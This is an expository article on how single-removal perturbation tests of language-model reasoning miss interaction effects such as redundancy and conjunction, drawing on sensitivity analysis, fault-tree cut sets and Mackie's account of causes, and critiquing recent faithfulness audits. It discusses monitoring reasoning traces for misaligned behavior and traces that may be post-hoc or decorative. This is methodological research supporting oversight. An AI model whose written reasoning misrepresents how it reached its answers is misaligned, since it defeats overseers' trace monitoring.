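# Interaction effects missed by single-input perturbation tests of model reasoning

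## Background: perturbation tests and the meaning of an interaction

A large language model is a program that continues text, and many of these models write out reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers want to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning, and which facts in the question it depends on. They usually remove one piece, run the model again and compare the two answers. If the answer changes, the piece mattered. If it stays the same, the piece may still have mattered, because two pieces can back each other up so that removing either one alone changes nothing. Statisticians call this kind of joint dependence an interaction, and they had ways of detecting it long before language models existed.

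### Premises, steps and traces

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an algebra problem about an invented people, the Huhulians. In the problem, 30% of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. These two statements are premises, meaning statements that the model receives in its input. The model must find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four televisions and pick one of five options. Before it answers, it writes that 30% own a television, that 24% of that group own four or more, and that 0.24 × 0.3 makes 7.2%. Each of these statements is a step, and the steps in order, up to the answer, form the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. A "unit" is either a premise or a step.

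The researcher decides where one step ends and the next begins. Lanham and colleagues cut at the end of each sentence and got traces of four steps on average. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a study of redundancy in newer models, cuts at paragraph breaks and before any sentence that opens with a typical reasoning phrase. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its traces average between 22 steps (for the model R1) and 70 (for Qwen3). The choice affects what a deletion removes. When two sentences carry the same information, deleting a step removes both if they share that step, but leaves one in place if they are in separate steps.

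### How a perturbation test works

A single-removal test first runs the model on an input or trace with all *k* units intact and records the answer. It then reruns the model once for each unit, with only that unit removed or altered, and records whether the answer changes. This takes *k* + 1 runs. The test is cheap because it needs no access to the model's internals. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) deletes one sentence at a time and puts the cost at one to two dollars per model and task.

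Perturbation tests of written reasoning go back to Lanham and colleagues. By 2023 researchers knew that models often answer better when they reason step by step first, and many had argued that the written steps also explain the answer. Lanham and colleagues tried four ways of disturbing the trace:

- cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer at once;
- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there;
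- rewording the beginning and letting the model write the rest;
- replacing the whole trace with dots.

The first two were meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces when its answer is already settled. The paper points out that a trace can be written before the answer without causing it.

Cutting the trace short removes everything after the cut, and after an inserted mistake the model rewrites the remainder, so neither intervention isolates a single step. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* includes a separate test, "leave-one-out step ablation", which deletes one step while keeping all the later ones and labels the step critical if its removal flips the answer. The older whole-trace tests are also still in use. One measure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the model's prediction changes,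 and unfaithful otherwise.

Auditors want reasoning traces to be faithful. Lanham and colleagues borrow a definition under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The practical motive is oversight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that people would like to monitor traces for signs of misaligned behavior, but that nothing in particular forces a trace to match the process that produced the answer. There is also far more to monitor than before. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) reports that a reasoning model now writes hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) of trace per turn.

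A perturbation test can show that the visible reasoning drives the answer, but not that the reasoning describes the process accurately. Lanham and colleagues offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and they say that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

### The response function

For any subset *S* of the *k* units, the response function *f*(*S*) gives the measured output when the model receives only the units in *S*. In the simplest version, *f*(*S*) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

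Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a rate or a probability is often more informative than a single answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, keep a subset of the reasoning steps, append a phrase that prompts for the final answer, draw five completions and take the fraction that are correct. The score is therefore a multiple of 0.2, and a subset counts as sufficient at 0.8 or above. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead use the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave with its full trace. The two measures target the same answer only when that original answer was right. When it was wrong, the first measures correctness and the second measures the stability of the wrong answer, so a step that misled the model will look harmful on the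 first measure and influential on the second.

A set of *k* units has 2<sup>*k*</sup> subsets, and *f* has a value for each. A single-removal test uses *k* + 1 of these values, one for the full set and one for each set with a single unit missing. That is 5 of 16 values for a four-step trace and 23 of about 4.2 million for a 22-step trace.

A unit's main effect, one summary of the full table, is the change in output when that unit goes from absent to present, averaged over all states of the other units. A single-removal test measures this change only in the state where every other unit is present.

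### Two clues, four runs

Suppose a model is asked who took a parcel, and it can name Dana only if the clues point to her. In one version, the clues are that Dana signed the receipt for the parcel and that a camera filmed her carrying it out, and either clue is enough. In another version, the clues are that the person who took the parcel works on the third floor and that only Dana works there, so the model needs both.

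Two clues allow four runs, and the interaction between them is the contrast

*f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither).

| Clues kept | Either clue suffices | Clues work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

The formula comes from comparing a joint change with the sum of the separate ones. When neither clue is present, adding both changes the output by *f*(both) − *f*(neither). Adding only the first changes it by *f*(first only) − *f*(neither), and likewise for the second. The contrast is the joint change minus the two separate changes. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, also define interactions as departures from additivity. A function is additive if the effect of every joint change equals the sum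 of the individual effects. For two units, starting with both clues and removing them gives the same contrast.

A contrast of −1 marks a redundancy, where either of two units (or groups of units) is enough, so losing one changes nothing. A contrast of +1 marks a conjunction, where the units work only together. Borgonovo and colleagues call positive interactions synergistic and negative ones antagonistic. "Antagonistic" fits clues badly, since the signature and the camera footage fully support the same conclusion, and the second clue just adds less once the first is there.

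The main effects do not distinguish the two puzzles. In the first, the signature raises the output by 1 when the footage is missing and by 0 when the footage is present, which averages to one half. In the second, the third-floor clue raises the output by 0 when the other clue is missing and by 1 when the other clue is present, which also averages to one half.

The run with neither clue is easy to skip, but only that run can distinguish clues that back each other up from clues that are irrelevant. If the model names Dana even with no clues, perhaps because it has seen the puzzle before, then all four values are 1 and the contrast is 0. Removing one clue leaves the answer unchanged, exactly as it does under redundancy. This could also happen with real questions. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of one set of grade-school science questions right without writing any reasoning.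 Nikankin and colleagues guard against the problem by keeping only questions that the model gets wrong without a reasoning trace in at least four out of five attempts.

Two complications arise when outputs are probabilities or there are many units. The first is that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.1 with no clues, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The contrast is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, a mild conjunction. But each clue doubles the probability whether or not the other is present, so the contrast is zero on a logarithmic scale. Statisticians call such an interaction removable. The two interactions in the table are not removable, because when the output takes only two values, any rescaling that keeps those values distinct leaves the contrast nonzero. An all-or-nothing redundancy is therefore a more robust finding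 than a small contrast between probabilities, which may only reflect the researcher's choice of scale.

The contrast between two units also depends on the state of the other units. Suppose the first puzzle had a third clue, such as a confession, that was also sufficient on its own. With the confession present, all four runs on the signature and the footage give 1, so their contrast is 0. Without the confession, the contrast is −1 again. A report on whether two steps interact is therefore incomplete without a description of what was done to the other steps.

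### What follows from a premise and what the answer responds to

The parcel puzzles involve two kinds of dependence that are easy to confuse: what the conclusion logically follows from, and what the model's answer responds to. A reader can work out the first by hand but has to run the model to determine the second. For example, the Huhulian answer of 7.2% does not follow without the 24% figure, but a model might still choose it from memory or by a lucky guess among the five options.

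A model's interactions can also differ from those in the puzzle. Suppose a model responds to the signature and never to the camera footage. The four runs, in the order of the table, then give 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the contrast is 0. The model's response function lacks the redundancy in the puzzle, so nobody can infer a model's interactions from the logic of the question.

For example, Zhao and colleagues change numbers in the earlier steps of a reasoning trace and leave a later, correct self-check unchanged. In one case the model outputs a wrong answer, as though the check were absent, but in another the check leads it back to the right answer.

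The opposite mistake is to conclude that a step was unused because perturbing it did not change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty describe a medical question about a man who has mottled skin on his feet, kidney injury and a raised count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) two weeks after a heart catheterization. The diagnosis is cholesterol embolization. Deleting the step about the eosinophils almost never changes the answer of the Claude model they tested, and they offer this as a sign that the reasoning is decorative. They may be right, but the skin and kidney findings so soon after the procedure also suggest cholesterol embolization, and a physician might well reach that diagnosis without the blood count. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model with several redundant routes to its answer would look decorative on their test.

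### The same problem in engineering and environmental modeling

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. The models are usually simulations of physical or economic systems, and the inputs are usually numbers with a range, such as a rainfall rate or a price, whereas a premise in a reasoning test is either present or absent. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, trace the field partly to the statistician Ronald Fisher's theory of experimental design from the 1920s and 1930s. By the 1950s, factorial designs, which vary several factors in the same experiment to expose their interactions, were widely used.

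Many modelers nevertheless vary one input at a time, which is the single-removal test in another setting. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, states that this method cannot account for interactions because it never varies several parameters together. The abstract of *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* acknowledges that statisticians have long known this, but calls one-at-a-time analysis the most popular practice in the literature.

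Published estimates differ on how common one-at-a-time analysis is. Tarantola and colleagues searched a database of 16,513 publications and found that global methods, which vary all the inputs together across their ranges, appear in roughly a fifth. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) read 280 highly cited papers and found a higher share: 41% used global methods, 34% varied one input at a time, and the rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Global papers outnumbered one-at-a-time papers by 38 to 16 in engineering and by 31 to 22 in environmental science. Highly cited papers probably show a field at its best, and Saltelli and colleagues add that keyword searches undercount the simpler global methods, so the true share may lie between the two figures. Global methods are much rarer in some fields. In *Sensitivity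 analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexibility in investment projects. They found that 66% used the one-at-a-time approach and four papers used a global one, although models in that field routinely multiply a quantity by a price, which is an interaction.

Ignorance only partly explains why modelers change one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues list more defensible reasons: modelers trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it, a simulation is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, and the cause of a change in output is obvious when only one input was altered. All three have counterparts in work on language models. A trace with one sentence removed still reads much like a normal trace, but one missing half its sentences may be unlike anything the model was trained on. And if the answer flips after a single deletion,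 it is clear which sentence was responsible.

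## What removing one premise at a time cannot show

If deleting one premise flips the answer, the answer depended on that premise while all the others were present. People often also infer that a premise did nothing if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged, or they treat the size of a change as the premise's share of the credit for the answer. Interactions between as few as two premises can make both inferences wrong.

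### Two units

The parcel puzzles already include a redundancy and a conjunction. Another case is an exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a coin starts heads up, and the two premises are that Ana turned it over and that Ben turned it over. The coin ends tails up with either premise alone, and heads up with both or neither.

In the table, the output for the coin is 1 if the model answers "heads", which is its answer on the full input. In the "no interaction" column, included for comparison, each unit adds 0.5 to the probability of the right answer, regardless of the other unit.

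| | No interaction | Redundancy | Conjunction | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the first only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the second only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from removing the first | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from removing the second | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two drops | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
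| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The single drops add up to the joint drop only in the first column.

When two premises are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of questions about long documents, describes this as a known weakness of removal-based explanation. The problem also affects teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one leaves its clone to do the same work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a redundant case in which the reference method gives three roles 3, 11 and 0 points, while leaving out one agent at a time gives them 0, 8 and 0.

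Under conjunction, when the answer needs both units, removing one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either unit causes the full drop, so the two drops add up to twice the drop from removing both. In a ten-step derivation that needs every step, they would add up to ten times the full drop. Dividing each drop by their sum does not give meaningful shares. Suppose the text of the Huhulian problem, where the answer is 24% of 30%, gave the 24% figure twice. Removing the 30% figure would change the answer, but removing either copy of the 24% figure would not. The 30% figure would then get all the credit, even though the answer also depends on the 24% figure.

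In the coin puzzle, a single-removal test marks both premises as critical, yet removing both leaves the answer unchanged. Adding Ana's premise raises the output by 1 when Ben's is present and lowers it by 1 when Ben's is absent, so its main effect is zero. In their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga note that in some models of system failure, one more component failure restores a broken system, and that this kind of reversal often indicates a modeling error. In ordinary text, a reversal need not be an error. The premise that the hall clock runs ten minutes fast helps a model that has a reading from that clock. If the only reading comes from an accurate phone, the same premise can hurt a model that subtracts ten minutes from any time it finds.

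The conjunction and coin columns also agree in every run that a single-removal test makes. They differ only in the run with neither unit.

### Six premises and two routes to the answer

With more units, a whole group can back up another group. Suppose the parcel puzzle has six premises:

- *a*: The person who took the parcel works on the third floor.
- *b*: Only Dana works on the third floor.
- *c*: The person who took the parcel left on a red bicycle.
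- *d*: Only Dana has a red bicycle.
- *e*: The parcel weighed two kilograms.
- *f*: The office has two elevators.

The model names Dana exactly when the premises it has establish that she took the parcel. The output is therefore 1 if the input contains *a* and *b*, or *c* and *d*, and otherwise 0. The last two premises are irrelevant. (In this example the letter *f* stands for the sixth premise, not the response function.)

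A single-removal test deletes one premise at a time from the full input. The model still has the bicycle premises when *a* or *b* is removed, the floor premises when *c* or *d* is removed, and both sets when *e* or *f* is removed. None of these removals changes the answer, so a researcher who assumes that the model uses a premise only if removing it changes the answer would call all six premises irrelevant.

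Starting with no premises and adding one at a time does not help either. The model cannot name Dana with no premises or with any single premise, because each route to the answer needs two. After 14 runs, seven with each method, every premise has scored zero twice.

The six premises have 64 subsets, and the model names Dana in 28 of them. The table sorts the removals by size.

| Premises removed | Possible removals | Removals that change the answer |
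|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

The output varies only in the three middle rows, which neither test covers. Premise *a* makes a difference whenever *b* is present and the bicycle route is incomplete, which holds in 12 of the 32 settings of the other five premises. Its main effect is therefore 0.375. Premises *b*, *c* and *d* have the same main effect, and *e* and *f* have main effects of zero. To catch such effects, some screening methods switch a unit on and off in randomly chosen contexts.

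The 14 runs show that some premises interact, but not which ones. The output is 1 with all the premises and 0 with none, and no single change accounts for any of that difference.

*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) proposes a way to measure interactions by changing each factor alone twice, once with all the others at their starting values and once with all the others at their final values. The first change in the model's output is the factor's individual effect. The second also includes every interaction that the factor takes part in, so subtracting the first from the second gives the combined effect of those interactions. The paper applies this method to a 45-factor model of core damage in a nuclear reactor, which takes 92 runs. The two tests rank the factors very differently. For example, failure of the heating and ventilation at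 one of the pumps ranks 26th by its individual effect and 3rd when its interactions are included.

According to the paper, the method is sure to detect interactions if the model is monotone, meaning that a change in a given factor always pushes the output the same way. The six-premise example is monotone, since adding a premise never takes the answer away, and the method still finds nothing. To see why, let each letter equal 1 if its premise is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is then

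*ab* + *cd* − *abcd*.

The last term stops the formula from counting the answer twice when both routes are complete. Premise *a* appears in *ab*, which contributes +1 on the full input, and in *abcd*, which contributes −1. These cancel, so the measured total is zero for *a*, and likewise for *b*, *c* and *d*. Monotonicity therefore does not guarantee a nonzero total. The reactor model avoids this problem because its formula only adds products of probabilities. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe such sums as a reasonably accurate approximation when failures are rare. Two complete routes to an answer may be common in a text, so the overlap term matters there.

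Removing two premises at a time does reveal the structure. Of the 15 pairs, only four change the answer (*ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*), because removing any of them breaks both routes. Removing *a* and *b* leaves the bicycle route, and removing *c* and *d* leaves the floor route. The other nine pairs include *e* or *f*, and removing any of them leaves at least one route complete.

The premises in these four pairs do not combine in an inference. The floor premise *a* and the bicycle premise *c*, for example, have no logical connection, and a model given only those two could not name Dana. A researcher who took a strong joint effect as a sign that two premises combine would get all four pairs wrong and miss the two pairs that do combine, *ab* and *cd*.

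### Minimal cut sets and the general rule

Reliability engineers would call each of the four pairs a minimal cut set. Ruijters and Stoelinga define a cut set as a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail, and a minimal cut set as one that contains no smaller cut set. In a reasoning test, a minimal cut set is a set of units whose joint removal changes the answer, while removing only some of them does not. Its counterpart is the minimal path set, a minimal set of components that keeps the system running as long as they all work, which corresponds to a minimal sufficient set of premises. The six-premise example has two minimal sufficient sets, *ab* and *cd*, and four minimal cut sets, each containing one premise from each route.

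A system's minimal cut sets can differ in size. Ruijters and Stoelinga's running example is a computer with one bus (the link between its parts), one power supply, two processors, and three memory units. It needs only one of the processors and two of the memory units to work. While the computer is in use, its minimal cut sets are the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors together, and any two memory units. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set of size one a single point of failure. A single-removal test finds only single points of failure, so on this computer it would flag the bus and the power supply and show no effect for the other five components.

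The number of units a researcher must remove to change the answer depends on how many separate sufficient sets the input contains. Suppose there are *r* such sets, no two of which share a unit, and that extra units never spoil a sufficient set. Then removing fewer than *r* units cannot change the answer, because each removed unit belongs to at most one of these sets, so at least one set stays whole and still yields the answer. The six-premise example has *r* = 2, so removing a single premise could not change the answer. If a document states a fact in five places and any one of them is enough, removing four or fewer units will not show that the answer depends on that fact.

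The rule gives only a minimum. Any two of the computer's three memory units are enough, so removing one changes nothing, even though any two such pairs share a unit and so are not separate routes.

Basu and Chakraborty get this rule backwards when they consider whether redundancy could explain why so few deletions change a language model's answer. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, each sufficient, then deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so at most 1/*k* of the steps should be necessary. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, 0.1% of its steps were necessary. They conclude that explaining this by redundancy would require at least 1,000 independent routes, which they reject as implausible.

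But if the fraction is at most 1/*k*, then a fraction of 0.001 means only that *k* is at most 1,000, which is true of two routes. The premise is also too weak. Disrupting one route has no effect on the answer while another is intact, so two separate routes are enough to bring the fraction down to zero. Any flip after a single deletion therefore shows that the trace did not have two separate routes, so the 37% reported for another model, MiniMax-M2.5, cannot mean "about three routes" as the paper suggests. Single deletions also cannot show that GPT-5.4 reasons redundantly, because a model that ignores its steps would produce a figure near zero too.

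### How much of the space single changes cover

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric case against one-at-a-time analysis in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Suppose a simulation has three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, so that every combination of values is a point in a cube. The modeler starts at the center, where every input is 0.5, and moves one input at a time to 0 or 1, leaving the others at 0.5. Each move ends in the middle of a face of the cube, so none reaches a corner, where all three inputs are extreme together.

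All these points lie on or inside the sphere that just touches the faces, so the volume of the sphere is a generous estimate of the region explored. As American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* works out, the ball fills the whole space in one dimension, 0.79 of it in two and about 0.52 in three. For an even number of dimensions *n* = 2*m*, the fraction is π<sup>*m*</sup> / (*m*! × 2<sup>*n*</sup>). With six inputs this gives about 8%, and with ten it gives

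π<sup>5</sup> / (120 × 1,024) ≈ 0.0025,

or a quarter of one percent. The rest of the space lies toward the corners, which multiply and move away as dimensions are added. The faces of a ten-dimensional cube are still 0.5 from the center, but its corners are about 1.58 away.

Even 0.25% overstates the method's coverage. Saltelli and colleagues point out that one-at-a-time points lie only on a "hypercross", the set of lines through the center parallel to the axes, and do not fill the sphere. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article for the university magazine UABDivulga, Saltelli describes the result as total blindness about what the model does when it can move freely. His example is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

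The volume measures how much of the space the modeler has left unexamined, not how much the modeler has got wrong. If the effects add up, the outputs along the lines through the center determine the output everywhere, including at the corners. Saltelli and colleagues make a similar exception for models proven to be linear. The geometry therefore shows that a one-at-a-time analysis would miss any interactions, but not that there are any.

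Each premise is either present or absent, so ten premises give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. These correspond only to the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, not to points inside it. A single-removal test covers the full input and the ten corners next to it, which is 11 combinations, or about 1.1% of the total. Adding the empty input and the ten inputs with only one premise brings the number covered to 22. Most combinations are far from both the full and the empty input, since 672 of the 1,024 lack four, five or six premises.

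### Whether the unexplored combinations matter

A researcher might accept all this and still defend single removals. People give models whole questions, and models write whole traces. Nobody asks who took the parcel after deleting half the evidence, so a model's answer to such a question may matter little. The analyst also chooses to treat all 1,024 combinations as equally important, and nothing about real use supports that choice. If most of the combinations never occur as real inputs, then 1.1% is not a worrying figure.

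Removing a particular fact is the correct way to test whether an answer would survive without it, and an average over hundreds of half-empty inputs would be a poor substitute. But when premises are redundant, single removals do not capture what happens near the full input. In the six-premise example, the informative inputs still contain four of the six premises. With ten premises, a researcher could test the full input, every single removal and every pair of removals in 56 runs, and every input would keep at least eight premises.

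Repeated evidence is also common in real inputs. *One Fact, Many Places* observes that relevance-based retrieval tends to gather copies of the same fact, because every copy is relevant. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares leave-one-out scoring with a slower method that averages each sentence's contribution over many subsets. It concludes that leave-one-out is faster but less robust, since real retrieval systems do not reliably filter out duplicate supporting sentences. Reasoning traces may be similar. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted or altered single steps, models could often still recover the answer from the remaining steps. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the traces.

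Several premises can also fail together. If premises *a* and *c* both come from the same unreliable witness, discrediting the witness removes both, and Dana is no longer the answer. In engineering, Ruijters and Stoelinga call this a common cause failure, as when a component and its spare come from the same manufacturer and share a defect. Testing each part separately would make the system look safe. Removing everything from one source is therefore a realistic way to test how an answer depends on its sources, even though it drops several premises at once.

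Removing several things at once may also simply break the model, producing a large joint effect that looks like an interaction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) controls for this when disabling components inside the small language model GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and its score is its margin in favor of the right name, normally 2.57. Disabling the three main components that supply the name lowers the margin by only 0.28, because backup components take over. Disabling the main and backup components together has an effect far from the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of disabling a random set of the same size roughly add up. The interaction is therefore specific to those components, not a result of removing many at once. An equivalent control for premises would be to remove random groups of the same size.

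The reply therefore supports testing pairs and natural groups close to the full input. It supports averaging over all possible subsets less strongly, because the objection about unrealistic inputs still largely applies there.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty as a problem about causes. In *The Cement of the Universe*, J. L. Mackie suggests that a cause is "necessary in the circumstances" for its effect (quoted in Ennis, 1982, *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*). This means that the effect would not have happened without the cause if the circumstances had otherwise been the same. A single-removal test applies the same criterion to premises.

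Mackie (1965) gives an earlier, more detailed account in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. More formally, *A* is an INUS condition of a result if "*A* and *X*, or *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for that result, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone.

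This definition sorts the six premises correctly. For premise *a*, *X* is the other floor premise *b*, and *Y* is the bicycle route. The same holds for *b*, *c* and *d* with the letters exchanged. Premises *e* and *f* belong to no minimal sufficient set. The definition works where single removal fails because it includes any premise that belongs to some route, even if the answer does not need that premise when every route is available.

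To be *the* cause of a particular event, *A* must be more than an INUS condition. Mackie adds that any sufficient condition without *A* must usually have been absent on that occasion. The full input includes the bicycle route, so *a* fails this requirement. Mackie discusses similar cases, now known as overdetermination, in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into it, or two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart together. The man would still have died if one bullet had missed, but not if both had. Mackie observes that people hesitate to call either bullet the cause, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle the matter.

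Mackie also identifies what a single removal can detect. He calls a factor "necessary *post factum*" (after the fact) if it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition that was present. In his example, a cricketer who is both a good batsman and the wicket-keeper (the fielder behind the batsman) is injured, so he does not bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury caused both. Similarly, if adding premises never overturns an answer, removing a premise changes the answer exactly when that premise belongs to every minimal sufficient set in the input. Otherwise, a set without that premise remains and still yields the answer.

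Joint removal also cannot show which premises a model used when more than one set would produce the answer. Mackie discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Scriven in which a man's condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at five, but an unrelated heart attack at 4:50 leads to his death at five instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it alone was the cause, even though he would have died at five without it. A model could likewise always use the floor premises and use the bicycle only when one of them is missing. In all 64 combinations, its output would match that of a model that works through both routes every time. A researcher can learn from the full set of runs which premises can produce the answer, but would need evidence from inside the model to learn which ones did so on the full input.

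## Published single-removal audits and what they support

Three studies from spring 2026 removed single pieces from recent models' reasoning or from their questions, and the answer usually stayed the same. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' written reasoning is decorative. Two of the studies also removed many steps at once, and the results sometimes contradict the conclusion that single removals suggest.

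### Necessity and sufficiency in 16 models

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, grade-school mathematics, sorting news stories into four topics, medical exam questions, commonsense questions and school science. Most results are based on several hundred questions. After telling each model to think step by step, they split its response into sentences, dropped any shorter than 15 characters and treated the rest as steps. For a response with *n* steps, they then ran 2*n* + 3 further prompts: *n* with one step missing, *n* with only one step, and three with all the steps in random order.

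Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that restore the original answer when no other step is included. Every prompt also contains the full question. Basu and Chakraborty multiply necessity by one minus sufficiency to get a single score, which is highest when removing any step changes the answer and no single step restores it.

Suppose a reasoning trace has two steps. If the model needs both to reach its answer, each step has a necessity of 1, a sufficiency of 0 and a score of 1. If either step is enough, each has a necessity of 0, a sufficiency of 1 and a score of 0. The score is also 0 if the model ignores both steps and answers from the question alone, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether the steps are redundant or unused.

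To separate such cases, Basu and Chakraborty also asked each model for an immediate answer to 100 questions per task and compared its accuracy with and without reasoning. They sort the results into three categories:

- **genuine reasoning**, where reasoning adds more than 20 points of accuracy and necessity is above 20%;
- **scaffolding**, where reasoning adds more than 20 points but necessity is 20% or lower;
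- **decoration**, where reasoning adds 20 points or less and necessity is also 20% or lower.

The audit classified 22 combinations of model and task, seven as genuine reasoning, six as scaffolding and nine as decoration. Its standard example of decoration is GPT-5.4 on film reviews, with a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%. On mathematics, GPT-5.4's figures are 8.8% and 80.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini is at the other extreme, with a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of under 2% on both tasks, and the audit classified its reasoning as genuine.

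### Kimi-K2.5 on grade-school mathematics

Kimi-K2.5, Basu and Chakraborty's main example of scaffolding, is the hardest case to explain. On grade-school mathematics, removing one step changes only 1.4% of its answers, and a single step is enough to recover the original answer 90.9% of the time. Yet the model gets 96% of the problems right with reasoning and 2% without. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this to mean that the structure of the reasoning helps but its content does not.

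Taken at face value, these figures indicate redundancy. If the model succeeds with any one step but fails with none, the response function is 1 for every subset except the empty one. The only minimal cut set is then the whole trace, and no single removal can change the answer. The main effects would also be small, because each step in a five-step trace would matter only when the other four were missing, which is one of the 16 possible settings of those four.

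It is hard to believe that almost any one sentence could help this much. The first sentence of a solution often restates a number from the question, so the model would have to do all the remaining work unaided, and the 2% figure suggests it cannot. Kimi's traces on this task average 5.5 steps. Cutting the full trace to a single step lowers accuracy by about 9 points, and removing that last step lowers it by nearly 90 more. The prompt also changes when the last step is removed, from "answer on the basis of this reasoning" to a bare request for an answer.

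The 2% figure for mathematics is suspect. On film reviews, Kimi scored 3% without reasoning, although there are only two possible verdicts and guessing would score about 50%. Either the model chose the wrong verdict almost every time, or it usually gave no verdict that the researchers' program could read. Basu and Chakraborty considered a formatting problem, but they got 0% with each of three versions of the prompt and took this as evidence that the model cannot answer without reasoning. However, a model that lacked the ability would still guess right about half the time, so a score of zero makes an output problem more likely. Guessing rarely works in mathematics, so a low score there is weaker evidence of an output problem. But because the same model did badly on the same kind of prompt, its true accuracy on mathematics without reasoning could be much higher than 2%.

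The puzzle also appears with DeepSeek-V3.2. On the same problems, reasoning adds 55 points, a more believable gain than Kimi's, while necessity is 3.6% and sufficiency is 93.4%.

Two more runs per question would help, one using the single-step prompt with no step in it and one using it with a step from an unrelated problem. If the model still gave its original answer with no step, it never needed the trace, or it worked the problem out again before replying. If it failed with no step but succeeded with an unrelated one, any text would be enough, as the word "scaffolding" implies. If only steps from the right problem worked, their content would matter, and the low necessity would suggest redundancy.

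### The control that is missing

None of the 2*n* + 3 prompts presents the complete trace in its original order. Basu and Chakraborty compare the model's answer to each altered prompt with its first response, which it gave to a different prompt, so a changed answer could come from the new prompt rather than the missing step. The shuffled prompts are the closest to a control because they contain every step. The table converts the published figures into the share of runs that returned the original answer.

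| Model and task | All steps, shuffled | One step missing | Only one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, film reviews | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 98.5% | 98.6% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, film reviews | 62% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra, mathematics | 9% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 16% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini, film reviews | 9% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

In every row, deleting one step does about as much damage as shuffling the steps without deleting any. For MiniMax and Nemotron, deleting all the steps but one does no more damage than deleting one. The mathematics rows are not conclusive, because order can matter in a calculation, but it is hard to see why a verdict on a film review should depend on the order of the steps.

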